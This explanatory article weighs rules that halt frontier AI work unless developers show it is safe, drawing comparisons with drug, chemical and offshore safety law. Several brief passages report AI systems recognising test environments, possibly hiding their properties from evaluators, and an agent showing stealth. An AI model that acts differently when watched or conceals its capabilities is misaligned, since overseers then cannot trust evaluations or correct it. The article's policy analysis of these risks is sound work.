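# Rules that halt frontier AI development unless developers show it is safe

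## Stopping on proof of danger and stopping without proof of safety

A default-halt rule for artificial intelligence (AI) requires a developer to stop, or not start, specified work on its most capable systems unless it has shown a reviewer that the work is safe enough. The reviewer might be a regulator, a licensed auditor or a court. The more familiar danger-triggered rule allows work to continue until evidence of danger meets a set condition. Choosing between the two mostly means deciding whether work should go ahead when nobody knows if it is safe.

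Frontier models are models at or near the highest capability at the time. A developer makes one by using an enormous amount of computation to adjust billions of numbers (the model's parameters) until the model predicts text, code and other data well. This training run can last months. Further training, on human feedback or on tasks with checkable answers, then turns this predictor into a model that follows instructions or carries out long tasks by itself. Along the way, the developer tests how useful the model is and runs dangerous capability evaluations, which measure whether it could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems.

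The company's own staff usually get the model before outsiders do, and use it to write code and do research, including research on the next model. The developer then releases the model, either by selling access over the internet while keeping the parameters private, or by publishing it as an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) reports that developers do most of their danger testing shortly before release, and that METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, considers this inadequate because risk arises earlier, in development and internal use.

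In a safety case, the people responsible for a system set out their evidence and explain, step by step, why it shows that the system is safe enough for a particular purpose in a particular setting. Britain formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Engineers who use the method keep the case up to date from the start of development until the system is retired.

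### Where the two rules differ

Suppose a developer has finished testing a model and wants to carry on. The evidence can stand in one of three states.

| State of the evidence | Danger-triggered rule | Default-halt rule |
|---|---|---|
| Danger shown | Work stops | Work stops |
| Safety shown | Work goes on | Work goes on |
| Neither shown | Work goes on | Work stops |

A danger-triggered rule and a default-halt rule have the same result when the evidence is conclusive. Both stop a model that has plainly helped a novice make a nerve agent, and both allow a model whose developer has shown it is safe. They differ only when the evidence is inconclusive. The danger-triggered rule then lets development continue, while the default-halt rule stops it.

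For a mature technology the bottom row may not matter much. An airliner of a familiar design has millions of flights behind it, and most questions about it have been answered. A new frontier model has no such record, and its developer often learns what it can do only after training it. Testers commonly find nothing dangerous in a new model, but that result shows neither danger nor safety, so the model stays in the bottom row. Suppose a rule tolerates a dangerous answer in at most one attempt in 100,000, and testers try 200 times to get one without success. At 95 per cent confidence, that result rules out only rates above about 1.5 per cent. Ruling out rates above one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 attempts without a dangerous answer, and those attempts would have to resemble what real attackers will try. The model may also behave differently when tested. *Affirmative safety* (2024),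 by Akash Wasil and colleagues, pointed to evidence that AI systems can sometimes recognise a testing environment.

### Burden of proof and standard of proof

People who want to reverse the rule usually say that the burden of proof should lie with the developer. The phrase covers both the duty to produce evidence and the risk of losing if the evidence is inconclusive. In a lawsuit, the two often fall on the same side. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* explains that a court does not look for facts itself, so a plaintiff who carries the burden loses if nobody introduces any evidence. The same plaintiff normally loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

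An AI law can easily assign the duty to produce evidence and the risk of a doubtful result to different parties. It could require every developer to run tests and hand over the results, but let work continue unless the regulator proves danger from them. The developer would then produce the evidence while the public carried the risk. In September 2026 US senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Such a power settles who must produce evidence, but not whether work stops when the proof is weak. The two rows of opinion on default halts differ on that second question.

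A rule can also shift the burden of proof to developers without halting anything. *The Conscience Fallacy* proposes that developers who keep their practices closed should have to show, after someone reports a harm, that their model did not cause it. This burden would apply in a liability claim, and the model would stay in use throughout.

The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be before the reviewer may accept a claim. Courts use several standards, from "more likely than not" in most civil cases to "beyond reasonable doubt" in criminal ones. A rule's strictness depends as much on this standard as on who carries the burden of proof. A reviewer who had to accept any safety claim that was more likely true than not would have to approve a case with a 40 per cent chance of being wrong. A danger-triggered rule that stopped work on reasonable suspicion could easily be stricter.

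The rule also sets an acceptable-risk threshold, the highest probability of a specified harm that it allows. The developer has to show that the risk is no higher than this threshold, and the standard of proof determines how sure the reviewer must be that it is. If a law requires strong evidence to find a model dangerous and equally strong evidence to find it safe, many models will meet neither standard. Most cases will then depend on whether the law requires proof of danger to stop development or proof of safety to continue it.

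### Coordinated pausing, a danger-triggered scheme

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, worked out a danger-triggered rule in some detail. Both were at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and they published the scheme in September 2023. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses.
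3. Other developers hear of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the model reaches a safety threshold.

The pause would cover training and deployment of the failed model and similar ones, as well as publication of related research. Developers would also restrict access to similar models already on the market. This is impossible for open-weight models, so participants would have to refrain from releasing frontier models with open weights. The pause is no milder in extent than a default halt, but it has a different trigger, which Alaga and Schuett named as a main difference between their scheme and a general moratorium.

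They described four versions: voluntary pausing under public pressure, a contract among developers, a single auditor who tests everyone's models, and a legal requirement. They thought the shared auditor came close to the best balance of desirability and feasibility, and worried that agreements among competitors might break antitrust law. In the legal version, developers must commission outside tests, and a regulator decides when paused work may restart. Even in that version, a developer may continue if the test results are inconclusive.

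The scheme depends on what counts as failing, which Alaga and Schuett left open. They wanted a very high danger threshold because a pause is so intrusive, but they also wanted to avoid passing dangerous models, and they acknowledged that these aims conflict. They cited a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent agreed that companies should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. That result concerns the top row of the table, where the two rules coincide. It doesn't show what the same experts would want done about a model that nobody can show to be either dangerous or safe.

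Alaga and Schuett suggested setting a stricter threshold for resuming work on a model than for pausing it, so a paused model might need to pass a more demanding and more varied set of tests. Suppose a test scores danger from 0 to 100, work pauses at 60, and a paused model must get down to 40 before work resumes. Work continues on a model that scores 50 and has never failed, but a model that once scored 70 and now scores 50 stays paused. Under this scheme, work first stops on proof of danger, then stays stopped until the developer shows the model is safe. Anyone who accepts the scheme therefore accepts a default halt for models that have failed, and the remaining dispute is over models with no failures.

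Company policies have a similar trigger. Since 2023, several developers have voluntarily published documents on how they will evaluate, monitor and control their most advanced systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one in which the company promises to stop development if its own assessment finds that a model has reached its "critical risk threshold" and the company cannot mitigate the risk.

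### From a forum post to "affirmative safety"

The reversed rule appeared in the AI debate a few months before coordinated pausing did. Wasil argued for it in a post titled *Shifting the burden of proof*. A copy appeared on a discussion forum on 25 April 2023 as *Reframing the burden of proof*, signed by Akash (2023). He was answering people working on evaluations who, in his view, treated a model as safe whenever evaluators failed to find danger. He had heard some of them say that companies should be free to deploy a model if ARC Evals, the testing group later renamed METR, could find nothing wrong with it.

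Wasil gave three main reasons. The harm from the worst outcome, the permanent destruction or disempowerment of humanity, would far outweigh the benefit of having safe AI a few years or decades sooner. Evaluators might never be able to detect every danger, especially in a model with incentives to hide its properties. And developers would have more money, expertise and access than any independent auditor, so it made sense for them to show that their models were safe. He compared this with US drug regulation, in which companies must do the research and wait for approval before they sell a drug.

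Wasil's post considered only models that already exist, not training runs. He did not think it more likely than not that the US government would adopt such a system and run it well. He also acknowledged that nobody had a concrete account of what evidence would suffice, though he suggested that a near-complete understanding of how a model makes its decisions might be enough. In a footnote he mentioned research into evidence that would show safety "beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard used in criminal courts. One can agree with him about who should carry the burden of proof and still choose a lower standard.

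By October 2023 the idea had been extended to training. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) called for "affirmative evidence of safety" before companies build or release certain systems. It criticised the companies' scaling policies for presuming AI development safe until auditors had clear evidence of dangerous capabilities. The report proposed two thresholds based on the amount of computation used. Development below the first, the "danger threshold", would be unrestricted, and developers above it would have to satisfy a regulator. Above the second, initially 10^24 operations, only a single international project could proceed. The report put the second threshold at around the size of ChatGPT, so today's frontier models would be prohibited outright, and the default-halt rule would have applied only between the two thresholds. The report also conceded that "AI experts do not know how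 to show affirmative safety", even though it made showing it a condition of development.

*Affirmative safety*, published by Wasil and colleagues in June 2024, made the condition more specific. It defined affirmative safety as a proactive case that a developer's activities keep risks below acceptable thresholds. Regulators would choose the categories of risk and set a numerical threshold for each. The paper's example thresholds included 1 in 100,000 for a major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons, the same for widespread loss of control over AI systems, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. A developer would then have to show only that the specified risks are small enough, rather than prove a model safe outright, and could in principle do so without perfect knowledge.

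The illustrative numbers lack a unit. A limit of one in 100,000 per model would allow a company that releases several models a year more total risk than a limit of one in 100,000 per year. Nuclear risk limits can also be misread. *Taking control* had presented a US figure of 0.1 per cent as a ceiling on the chance of raising cancer risk near a reactor. According to a footnote in the 2024 paper, the comparable figure for reactor accidents means 0.1 per cent of certain other risks that Americans already face, not a 0.1 per cent probability of an accident. The evidence available by then also fell short of what such rules would demand. Wasil and colleagues found no case in which research into the inner workings of neural networks had produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen an argument for safety.

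Later proposals took up the term and the idea. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends "an affirmative safety regime" in which developers must demonstrate safety cases and governments build the capacity to check them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes gradual steps in which companies first notify the government of planned training runs, later submit a structured case that a run is acceptably safe, and eventually might need approval before they begin. The early steps require developers to produce more evidence, but only the approval requirement would stop them when the evidence is inconclusive. A country could therefore adopt the early steps and still have a rule that stops development only on proof of danger.

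### The question in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They warned that automated AI research might push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance, whatever rule is used. They did not ask for a default halt. On 12 September Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed an essay by Amodei in favour of pacing, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, while the former Trump official David Sacks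 highlighted the objection that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. Bills of both kinds are before Congress or on the way. Two include emergency powers triggered by danger. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The SAFE AI Act, so far an outline, would include emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", in the words of Jacobs, one of its sponsors, in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would instead pause advanced development by default until a new federal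 department has written safety rules, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

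## How drug, chemical and offshore safety law reversed the burden

Several industries already work under a reversed burden of proof, some since the 1930s. Their laws differ on what happens if the regulator doesn't respond, perhaps because it is short of staff or cannot decide. If silence counts as permission, a company can go ahead without anyone having accepted its evidence, even where the law requires it to prove safety.

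| Law | What the company must submit | If the regulator says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| US drugs, 1938 | Safety tests | Sale may begin after 60 days |
| US drugs, 1962 | Safety tests and evidence that the drug works | No sale |
| US new chemicals, 1976 | A notice and any test data it already has | Manufacture may begin after 90 days |
| US new chemicals, 2016 | Much the same | No manufacture |
| EU chemicals, 2006 | A file of prescribed data | Manufacture may begin after three weeks |
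| British offshore installations, 1992 | A safety case | No operation |

### Medicines in the United States

In September and October 1937, a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 15 states, according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Its maker had dissolved a new drug in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze and had not tested the mixture. The FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's history, recounts that a bill to tighten the drug laws had been stuck in Congress for five years until public outcry over the deaths pushed it through.

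The resulting 1938 Act barred companies from selling a new drug across state lines until an application with full reports of safety tests had taken effect (copy posted by the Farm-to-Consumer Legal Defense Fund, 2018). The Act required officials to refuse the application if the tests showed the drug to be unsafe, or if the results were inconclusive and so did "not show that such drug is safe".

In practice the law stopped a drug only if an official acted in time. An application took effect on the sixtieth day after filing unless the government postponed that date, which it could do only up to the 180th day after filing. To refuse an application, the government had to give notice and a chance for a hearing, then issue the refusal before the deadline. Otherwise the company could sell the drug, even if nobody had read the application. Once the drug was on sale, the burden also shifted to officials,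 who could suspend it only if new experience or new tests showed it to be unsafe, or if the application contained a false statement.

Thalidomide tested this arrangement in September 1960, when the Merrell company applied to sell the drug in the United States as a sedative. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA medical officer, refused to approve it despite intense pressure from the company, according to FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*. She thought the clinical evidence was too thin, particularly on long-term toxicity. About a year later, foreign health officials linked thalidomide to severe limb defects in newborn babies. The drug caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, while the FDA identified 17 cases in the United States.

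The thalidomide case is a strong example for supporters of default halts. When the application arrived, nobody had shown that the drug harmed unborn children, so a rule that required evidence of danger would have given Kelsey little basis to act. She could hold the drug back because the company had not shown it was safe. But the outcome still depended on her persistence, because the application would have taken effect automatically if she had set it aside.

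The American thalidomide cases happened because the 1938 Act controlled sales but exempted drugs that experts were using only for investigation. Merrell never had permission to sell thalidomide, but it gave the drug to nearly 20,000 patients for testing. An AI rule that covered only public release would leave a similar gap for a developer's internal use.

Congress had been working on a drug bill since 1959, mostly out of concern about prices. Thalidomide turned it into a safety law, and Congress dropped the price controls. Under the *Drug Amendments of 1962* (U.S. Congress, 1962), a company cannot sell a new drug until the government approves it. The regulator has 180 days, or longer if the applicant agrees, to approve the application or offer a hearing. If it misses the deadline, the drug stays off the market. The amendments also allowed the regulator to demand animal tests before human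 trials. For drugs already on sale, the regulator must now withdraw approval if new evidence, taken together with the old, leaves the drug "not shown to be safe", whereas previously the new evidence had to prove the drug unsafe.

Companies also had to supply "substantial evidence" that a drug works. Congress defined this as adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones, from which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug would have its claimed effect. This standard specifies the kind of test required and who is competent to judge the result, but it doesn't set a probability that the drug must meet. The U.S. Code's *New drugs* still bans selling a new drug without approval.

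The 1962 law also ordered a review of drugs that had come to market on proof of safety alone. The FDA eventually judged about a third of those introduced between 1938 and 1962 to be ineffective. Earlier reviewers had usually had no power to ask whether a drug worked, so these were not mistakes on their part. But companies had mostly proved only what the law required, and anyone drafting a list of AI risks should expect developers to do the same. The benefits of the 1962 rule are harder to count than its delays, and the FDA acknowledges two decades of debate over whether it slowed access to medicines.

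### New chemicals in the United States

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 was much weaker. A company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making a new chemical. *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished* explains that the company had to submit any safety data it had, but did not have to produce new data first. If the EPA did not act within the notice period, the company could start manufacturing.

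The EPA could try to stop a chemical because too little was known about it. U.S. Code's *Manufacturing and processing notices* (2011), which preserves the old text, shows how much work that took:

1. The EPA had to find that the information was insufficient, and also that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk or would reach people or the environment in substantial quantities.
2. It had to propose an order at least 45 days before the notice period ended.
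3. The company then had 30 days to file objections, and a valid objection kept the order from taking effect.
4. Unless the objections changed its mind, the EPA had to ask a federal court for an injunction.

Under this law the EPA issued risk determinations for about 20 per cent of new submissions. It dropped the other 80 per cent from further review and let them go to market, according to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*. Its scientists may still have considered them, since they had a database of related chemicals and could often estimate how a new one would behave from its structure. But the law did not require them to document or publish a conclusion that a chemical was safe.

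The 2016 reform followed years of growing dissatisfaction, especially after a court threw out most of the EPA's asbestos ban in 1991, rather than any single disaster. The amended U.S. Code bars a company from manufacturing a chemical until the EPA has reviewed the company's notice and reached a finding. If the EPA finds that the chemical is "not likely to present an unreasonable risk", the company may start at once. If the EPA finds an unreasonable risk, it must act against it. Congress also replaced an "and" in the old test with an "or", so insufficient information alone now obliges the EPA to issue an order.

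If the EPA misses its deadline, it must normally refund the company's fee, and it still has to decide. EPA's *Regulatory Determinations made under Section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* states that nobody may manufacture the chemical in the meantime. Exemptions cover, for instance, small quantities used only in research and chemicals made in volumes of up to 10,000 kilograms a year that have passed a separate review.

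When evidence about a chemical's safety is inconclusive, an EPA order can let a company manufacture it within limits while the company gathers the missing data, instead of halting manufacture completely. An AI rule could do the same, for example by allowing a developer to study a model in a secured facility but not to release it.

The main known result is delay. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the EPA typically met the 90-day limit in less than 10 per cent of the reviews it completed from 2017 through 2022. In January 2026, 446 new chemicals were under review, according to the *New Chemicals Analysis* (2026) by the American Chemistry Council, a trade association. Of these, 409 had waited more than 90 days and 307 had waited a year or more. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reported a wider count of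 submissions, which fell from 584 in January to 571 on 1 June. By then the EPA had made only 13 "not likely" findings that year. These figures don't measure how much illness the restrictions have prevented, which would be far harder to count.

People who know the programme well disagree about the cause. Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* describes a Senate hearing in March 2026 on a bill to speed up reviews. Richard Engler, a chemist at that firm who testified for an industry coalition, blamed vague wording in the law, which in his view had led the EPA to restrict the vast majority of new chemicals. Michal Freedhoff, who ran the EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, blamed a lack of resources and said about a quarter of EPA staff had left in the past year. Vague wording and a lack of resources could easily both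 be causes.

The hearing also showed how a default halt can be undone. Senator Alex Padilla worried that the bill would let chemicals through whenever an understaffed EPA missed a deadline, which Freedhoff compared to going back to the 1976 law. Bergeson & Campbell disagreed, finding no such route to market in the draft except through one special pathway. By mid-2026 nobody had formally introduced the bill, and in September a stopgap spending law only extended the EPA's power to charge fees (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*). Once a queue has grown long enough, treating a regulator's silence as consent starts to look like an administrative fix, but it would put the burden back on the regulator.

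### "No data, no market" in the European Union

The European Union's REACH regulation, adopted in 2006, has an article headed "No data, no market". Companies must register a substance before making or importing a tonne or more of it a year, and they must supply more information as the tonnage rises. The EU adopted the regulation more to fill a gap in knowledge than in response to any one accident. Europe already required tests on new substances, but roughly 100,000 older ones had stayed on the market with no general duty to test them.

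The slogan sounds stricter than the procedure is. The European Chemicals Agency has three weeks to check that a registration is complete, and if it raises no objection, the company may start. This check does not cover the quality of the data, which the agency examines later and only for a share of the files. The EU raised the minimum share from 5 to 20 per cent in 2020, after closer checks had repeatedly found required data missing.

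REACH has produced information on the more than 20,000 substances that companies have registered. For most substances, though, it shifts only the duty to produce evidence onto companies. A company with a complete but unconvincing file can go ahead, and the public bears the risk until someone looks more closely. REACH requires permission only for a limited list of especially hazardous substances.

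### Piper Alpha and the British offshore regime

In the 1980s Britain regulated its North Sea oil platforms mainly through detailed technical rules and government inspections. On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform started a pump without knowing that a maintenance crew had removed a safety valve from its pipework. Flammable gas liquids escaped and exploded. Gas pipelines connecting Piper Alpha to other platforms then burst and fed the fire. The disaster killed 167 people, including two rescuers, and 61 people on the platform survived.

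Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in November 1990. He found that the platform's permit system, which should have warned the night shift about the missing valve, had broken down. He also thought the official inspections were far too superficial to test whether the platform was safe. An inspector had visited weeks before the fire. The technical rules covered each piece of equipment separately, and nobody had to work out how a leak, a disabled pump and a neighbouring platform's pipeline might combine.

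Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them. The most important was to require the operator of every installation to submit a safety case. He also recommended moving responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which was responsible for oil production too, to the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace safety regulator.

The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 required an operator to prepare a safety case that identified what could cause a major accident, assessed the risks, and showed how its equipment and management kept them under control. The operator could not run the installation until the regulator had accepted the case, so the installation stayed shut if the regulator did not respond. Platforms that were already working had until November 1995 to get their cases accepted. Later versions of the regulations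 kept the basic rule.

No fire or explosion on a British installation since Piper Alpha has killed people on that scale. This is only limited evidence that the regulations work, because such disasters were always rare. Piper Alpha came 21 years after the first North Sea gas reached Britain. If disasters of that size struck at random about once every 21 years, there would be roughly a one in five chance of seeing none in the 33 years since the regulations took effect. Oil and gas leaks are a better guide because they are more frequent. They have fallen considerably since the 1990s, though the industry has also shrunk. An accepted safety case also doesn't guarantee safety. A British Nimrod military aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire and crashed in 2006.

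### What these regulators had to work with

Congress could demand controlled clinical trials in 1962 because medical researchers already knew how to run them. Many drug companies did not, and according to the FDA they set up rigorous research programmes for the first time after the law passed. A default-halt rule can therefore spread a good test through an industry quickly, but it is much less clear that it can produce one where none exists. AI developers have many tests for dangerous capabilities but no agreed test that would show a frontier model to be safe.

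Regulators also knew, more or less, how these products fail. Offshore engineers can list the main ways a platform might catch fire or collapse, and they can calculate how long a refuge would protect the crew from smoke and heat. Chemists can compare a new molecule with related ones. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* argues that AI safety cases have relied too heavily on testing the finished system, whereas aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development. Drug regulators did not know every way a product could fail, as thalidomide showed, but they could refuse a drug with too little evidence behind it, and they had a fair idea of what better evidence would look like.

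Finally, drugs and offshore platforms have more limited uses than frontier models. A drug has a fixed composition, a dose and a label, and regulators judge whether it is safe under the conditions on that label. A platform stands in one place and does one job. The uses of a chemical are harder to define, since the EPA has to consider uses that a company does not intend but that are reasonably foreseeable. Engler named the phrase "reasonably foreseeable" as one source of the delays. A frontier model can write software, answer medical questions and operate other programs, and its users keep finding new things to do with it. A reviewer would have to judge uses that nobody has listed, or approve the model only for certain uses and require the developer to show that it can prevent the rest.

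## Deciding whether the developer should carry the burden

Without an agreed test for whether a frontier model is safe, the case for putting the burden of proof on developers rests mostly on who can find out about a model's risks and which mistakes people could correct afterwards.

### Who can find things out

A developer knows what data went into its model, how the model behaved at each stage of training and which safeguards failed in testing, while outsiders have to ask for this information. Wasil made this point about AI in 2023, but it was already familiar from other industries. The American law professor Sachs argued in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011) that companies should have to research and justify the risks they create. He noted that 35 years after the 1976 chemicals law, the United States had basic toxicity data for only a few thousand of the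 84,000 chemicals that companies had put on the market. According to Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener worries that shifting the burden leads to overregulation, but still supports the shift because the company is best able to produce the information.

Developers' better access is a good reason to make them produce the evidence, but it doesn't by itself justify halting their work when the evidence is inconclusive. If another month of testing would settle the doubt, it makes sense to stop the developer until it has done the tests. If nobody knows how to settle the doubt, the developer's access doesn't help, and the halt needs another justification.

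Developers also lack some of the information. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that a customer acquires the model without the controls and oversight that made it safe in the developer's hands. It recommends that developers supply each model with a safety justification that lists the conditions of use, as makers of railway and car components do. The customer would then be responsible for meeting those conditions.

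### Harm that nobody can undo

Governments have usually let a new technology spread and dealt with problems as they appeared. They restricted DDT, leaded petrol and asbestos only after years of use. Waiting works if the early damage is tolerable and someone can stop it once people notice. An engineered pandemic might not meet either condition.

Irreversible harm can be a reason to wait even when the danger is fairly unlikely. The economist Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, draws on an older argument about wilderness. A country that preserves a valley can still build on it later, but it can't restore the valley after building. If people will soon know more about the valley's worth, keeping the choice open is itself valuable, and economists call this option value. Similarly, a regulator can lift a halt on AI development next year but can't reverse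 a pandemic that AI helped cause.

A halt has option value only if people learn something during it that leads to better tests or safeguards. Delay can also do permanent harm, since people may die waiting for a treatment that the halt held back.

Some opponents of advance approval would rather compensate people after harm occurs. AEI's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, a paper from a Washington think tank, favours rules for particular uses of AI and ways of redressing harm. Sachs would leave some dangers, such as skydiving and chainsaws, to liability and insurance. He wanted advance approval for serious threats that such remedies handle badly, for example because the company could never pay for the damage or the victims never agreed to the risk. An AI-assisted pandemic fits that description, unlike bad tax advice from a chatbot. Victims may also find it hard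 to get redress under current law. *The Conscience Fallacy* notes that California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents but has created no new liability for harm caused by AI.

The argument from irreversible harm is therefore strong for a short list of extreme harms, but it gives little reason to reverse the burden of proof for everything a model might get wrong.

### Precaution on both sides

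Default-halt rules are one form of the precautionary principle, a loose family of ideas about acting before the science is certain. Under the mild version, which governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A stronger version, the 1998 Wingspread statement by a group of scientists, lawyers and activists, puts the burden of proof on "the proponent of the activity, rather than the public".

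Sunstein accepted the mild version of the precautionary principle but rejected the strong one. He argued that the strong version forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option creates some risk. A strict drug regulator protects patients from poorly tested medicines but also blocks medicines that would have saved others. A country that bans nuclear power may well burn more coal. Tight limits on arsenic in tap water could make the water so expensive that people dig private wells, which may contain more arsenic. He thought people miss these effects partly because they feel losses more keenly than missed gains. An AI halt would have similar effects, because the halted model might have sped up medical research or replaced an older, less safe model.

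Sachs replied that Sunstein had criticised an extreme version of strong precaution. Sunstein defined it as requiring regulation for any possible risk, even if the evidence was speculative and the cost high. In Sachs's version, the threat must be serious and the evidence credible, and the legislature decides what the company has to show. It could ask the company to show that the benefits outweigh the risks, so that the decision takes lost benefits into account. It could also write exceptions, like the one in the treaty restricting DDT that lets countries keep using it against mosquitoes that spread malaria. And every US state bans unlicensed people from practising medicine, although this leaves some patients without a doctor.

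Sachs is right that a law can reverse the burden without contradicting itself. But states know how to examine doctors, and the licensing rule would look much worse if their examiners failed 40 per cent of competent candidates. A weaker form of Sunstein's criticism still holds. Wanting to be careful doesn't settle who should carry the burden, because someone still has to compare the harm from letting dangerous things through with the harm from stopping safe ones.

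### Making the danger plausible

Many opponents of reversing the burden of proof accept strict rules for dangerous products but want someone to establish the danger first. Adam Thierer, whom Kaivanto quotes, would generally permit new technologies "unless a compelling case can be made" that they will seriously harm society. Opponents worry that otherwise anyone could stop an invention by imagining a disaster. Genetically modified food gives this worry some support, since many people still believe it is unsafe despite decades of research suggesting otherwise.

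One reply is that a general case for danger can shift the burden of proof to the developers of specific systems. A regulator doesn't have to prove that each proposed nuclear reactor would melt down, because reactors are known to be capable of it. On this view, whoever wants the rule must first show that a class of systems could plausibly cause grave harm. Each developer in that class must then show that its own system is safe enough. Sachs's demand for credible evidence of a serious threat has much the same effect.

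For frontier models, the general case is no longer hard to make. Employees of the leading developers made it in *Pacing the Frontier*. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* cites an incident involving an OpenAI agent and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which the agent showed stealth and an awareness of its own situation. The case requires only that a catastrophe be plausible, even if none of this makes one likely. The rule does have to cover a narrow class of models, because worries about agents that work unsupervised for days don't justify halting a program that sorts photographs.

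### A worked illustration

In this made-up example, 10 of 100 new models are dangerous and 90 are safe. Under a danger-triggered rule, a test catches 80 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly stops 5 per cent of the safe ones. Under a default-halt rule, reviewers accept the safety cases of 60 per cent of the safe models and 5 per cent of the dangerous ones.

| Rule | Dangerous models that proceed | Safe models that proceed |
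|---|---|---|
| Danger-triggered | 2 | 85.5 |
| Default-halt | 0.5 | 54 |
| Difference | 1.5 | 31.5 |

The default halt blocks an additional 1.5 dangerous models and 31.5 safe ones. That is 21 safe models for each dangerous one, so putting the burden on the developer is worthwhile only if one dangerous model does more harm than 21 wrongful halts. A wrongful halt might delay a model by a few weeks or forfeit its whole value, depending on how soon the developer can return with better evidence.

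The figure of 21 depends heavily on some of the inputs. Each row below changes only one input.

| Change | Reversal pays if one dangerous model costs more than |
|---|---|
| None | 21 wrongful halts |
| The test wrongly stops 10% of safe models, not 5% | 18 |
| The test catches 4 of the 10 dangerous models, not 8 | 5.7 |
| Reviewers pass 90% of safe models, not 60% | 3 |
| Reviewers pass 15% of dangerous models, not 5% | 63 |
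| 30 models in 100 are dangerous, not 10 | 5.4 |
| 1 model in 100 is dangerous, not 10 | 231 |

Whether to reverse the burden of proof depends most on the share of models that are dangerous, which is also the input people know least about. The reviewers' skill matters nearly as much. If they passed 20 per cent of the dangerous models, they would let through as many as the test does, and reversing the burden would never be worthwhile. The test's false alarms hardly affect the decision.

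The row with the weaker test shows why immature tests strengthen the case for reversing the burden. In the original example, a model that passes the test still has about a 2.3 per cent chance of being dangerous (2 out of 87.5), down from 10 per cent before the test. If the test catches only 4 of the 10 dangerous models, that chance is 6.6 per cent, so the regulator learns rather little from a pass.

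But reviewers rely on much the same science as testers. Suppose the test catches only 4 dangerous models, and the reviewers, who can't tell safe models from dangerous ones either, pass 30 per cent of each. The default halt then keeps back 3 more dangerous models and 58.5 more safe ones, or 19.5 safe models for each dangerous one, which is close to the original ratio. Immature tests are a good reason to reverse the burden only if a safety case can draw on better evidence than those tests provide.

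Kaivanto works out a more general version using signal detection theory, a way of deciding where to set an alarm when the signal is noisy. The regulator asks how many times likelier a test result would be if the model were dangerous than if it were safe. It should stop the model when that number is higher than:

(share of safe models ÷ share of dangerous models) × (cost of a wrongful halt ÷ cost of a wrongful approval)

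With 90 safe models and 10 dangerous ones, the first fraction is 9. If a wrongful approval is 9 times as bad as a wrongful halt, the limit is 1, and the regulator stops a model when the result is more likely to come from a dangerous model than a safe one. If a wrongful approval is 900 times as bad, the limit is 0.01. The regulator then stops the model unless the result is at least 100 times as likely to come from a safe model as from a dangerous one, so the developer in effect carries a fairly heavy burden of proof.

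If the tests carry no information, the best policy in Kaivanto's model is either to stop everything or to allow everything, depending on which mistake has the higher expected loss. People who disagree only slightly about the losses can then end up on opposite sides. Kaivanto expects this sort of polarisation wherever the public stops trusting the science, with one camp demanding an end to all restrictions on AI and the other an end to its development.

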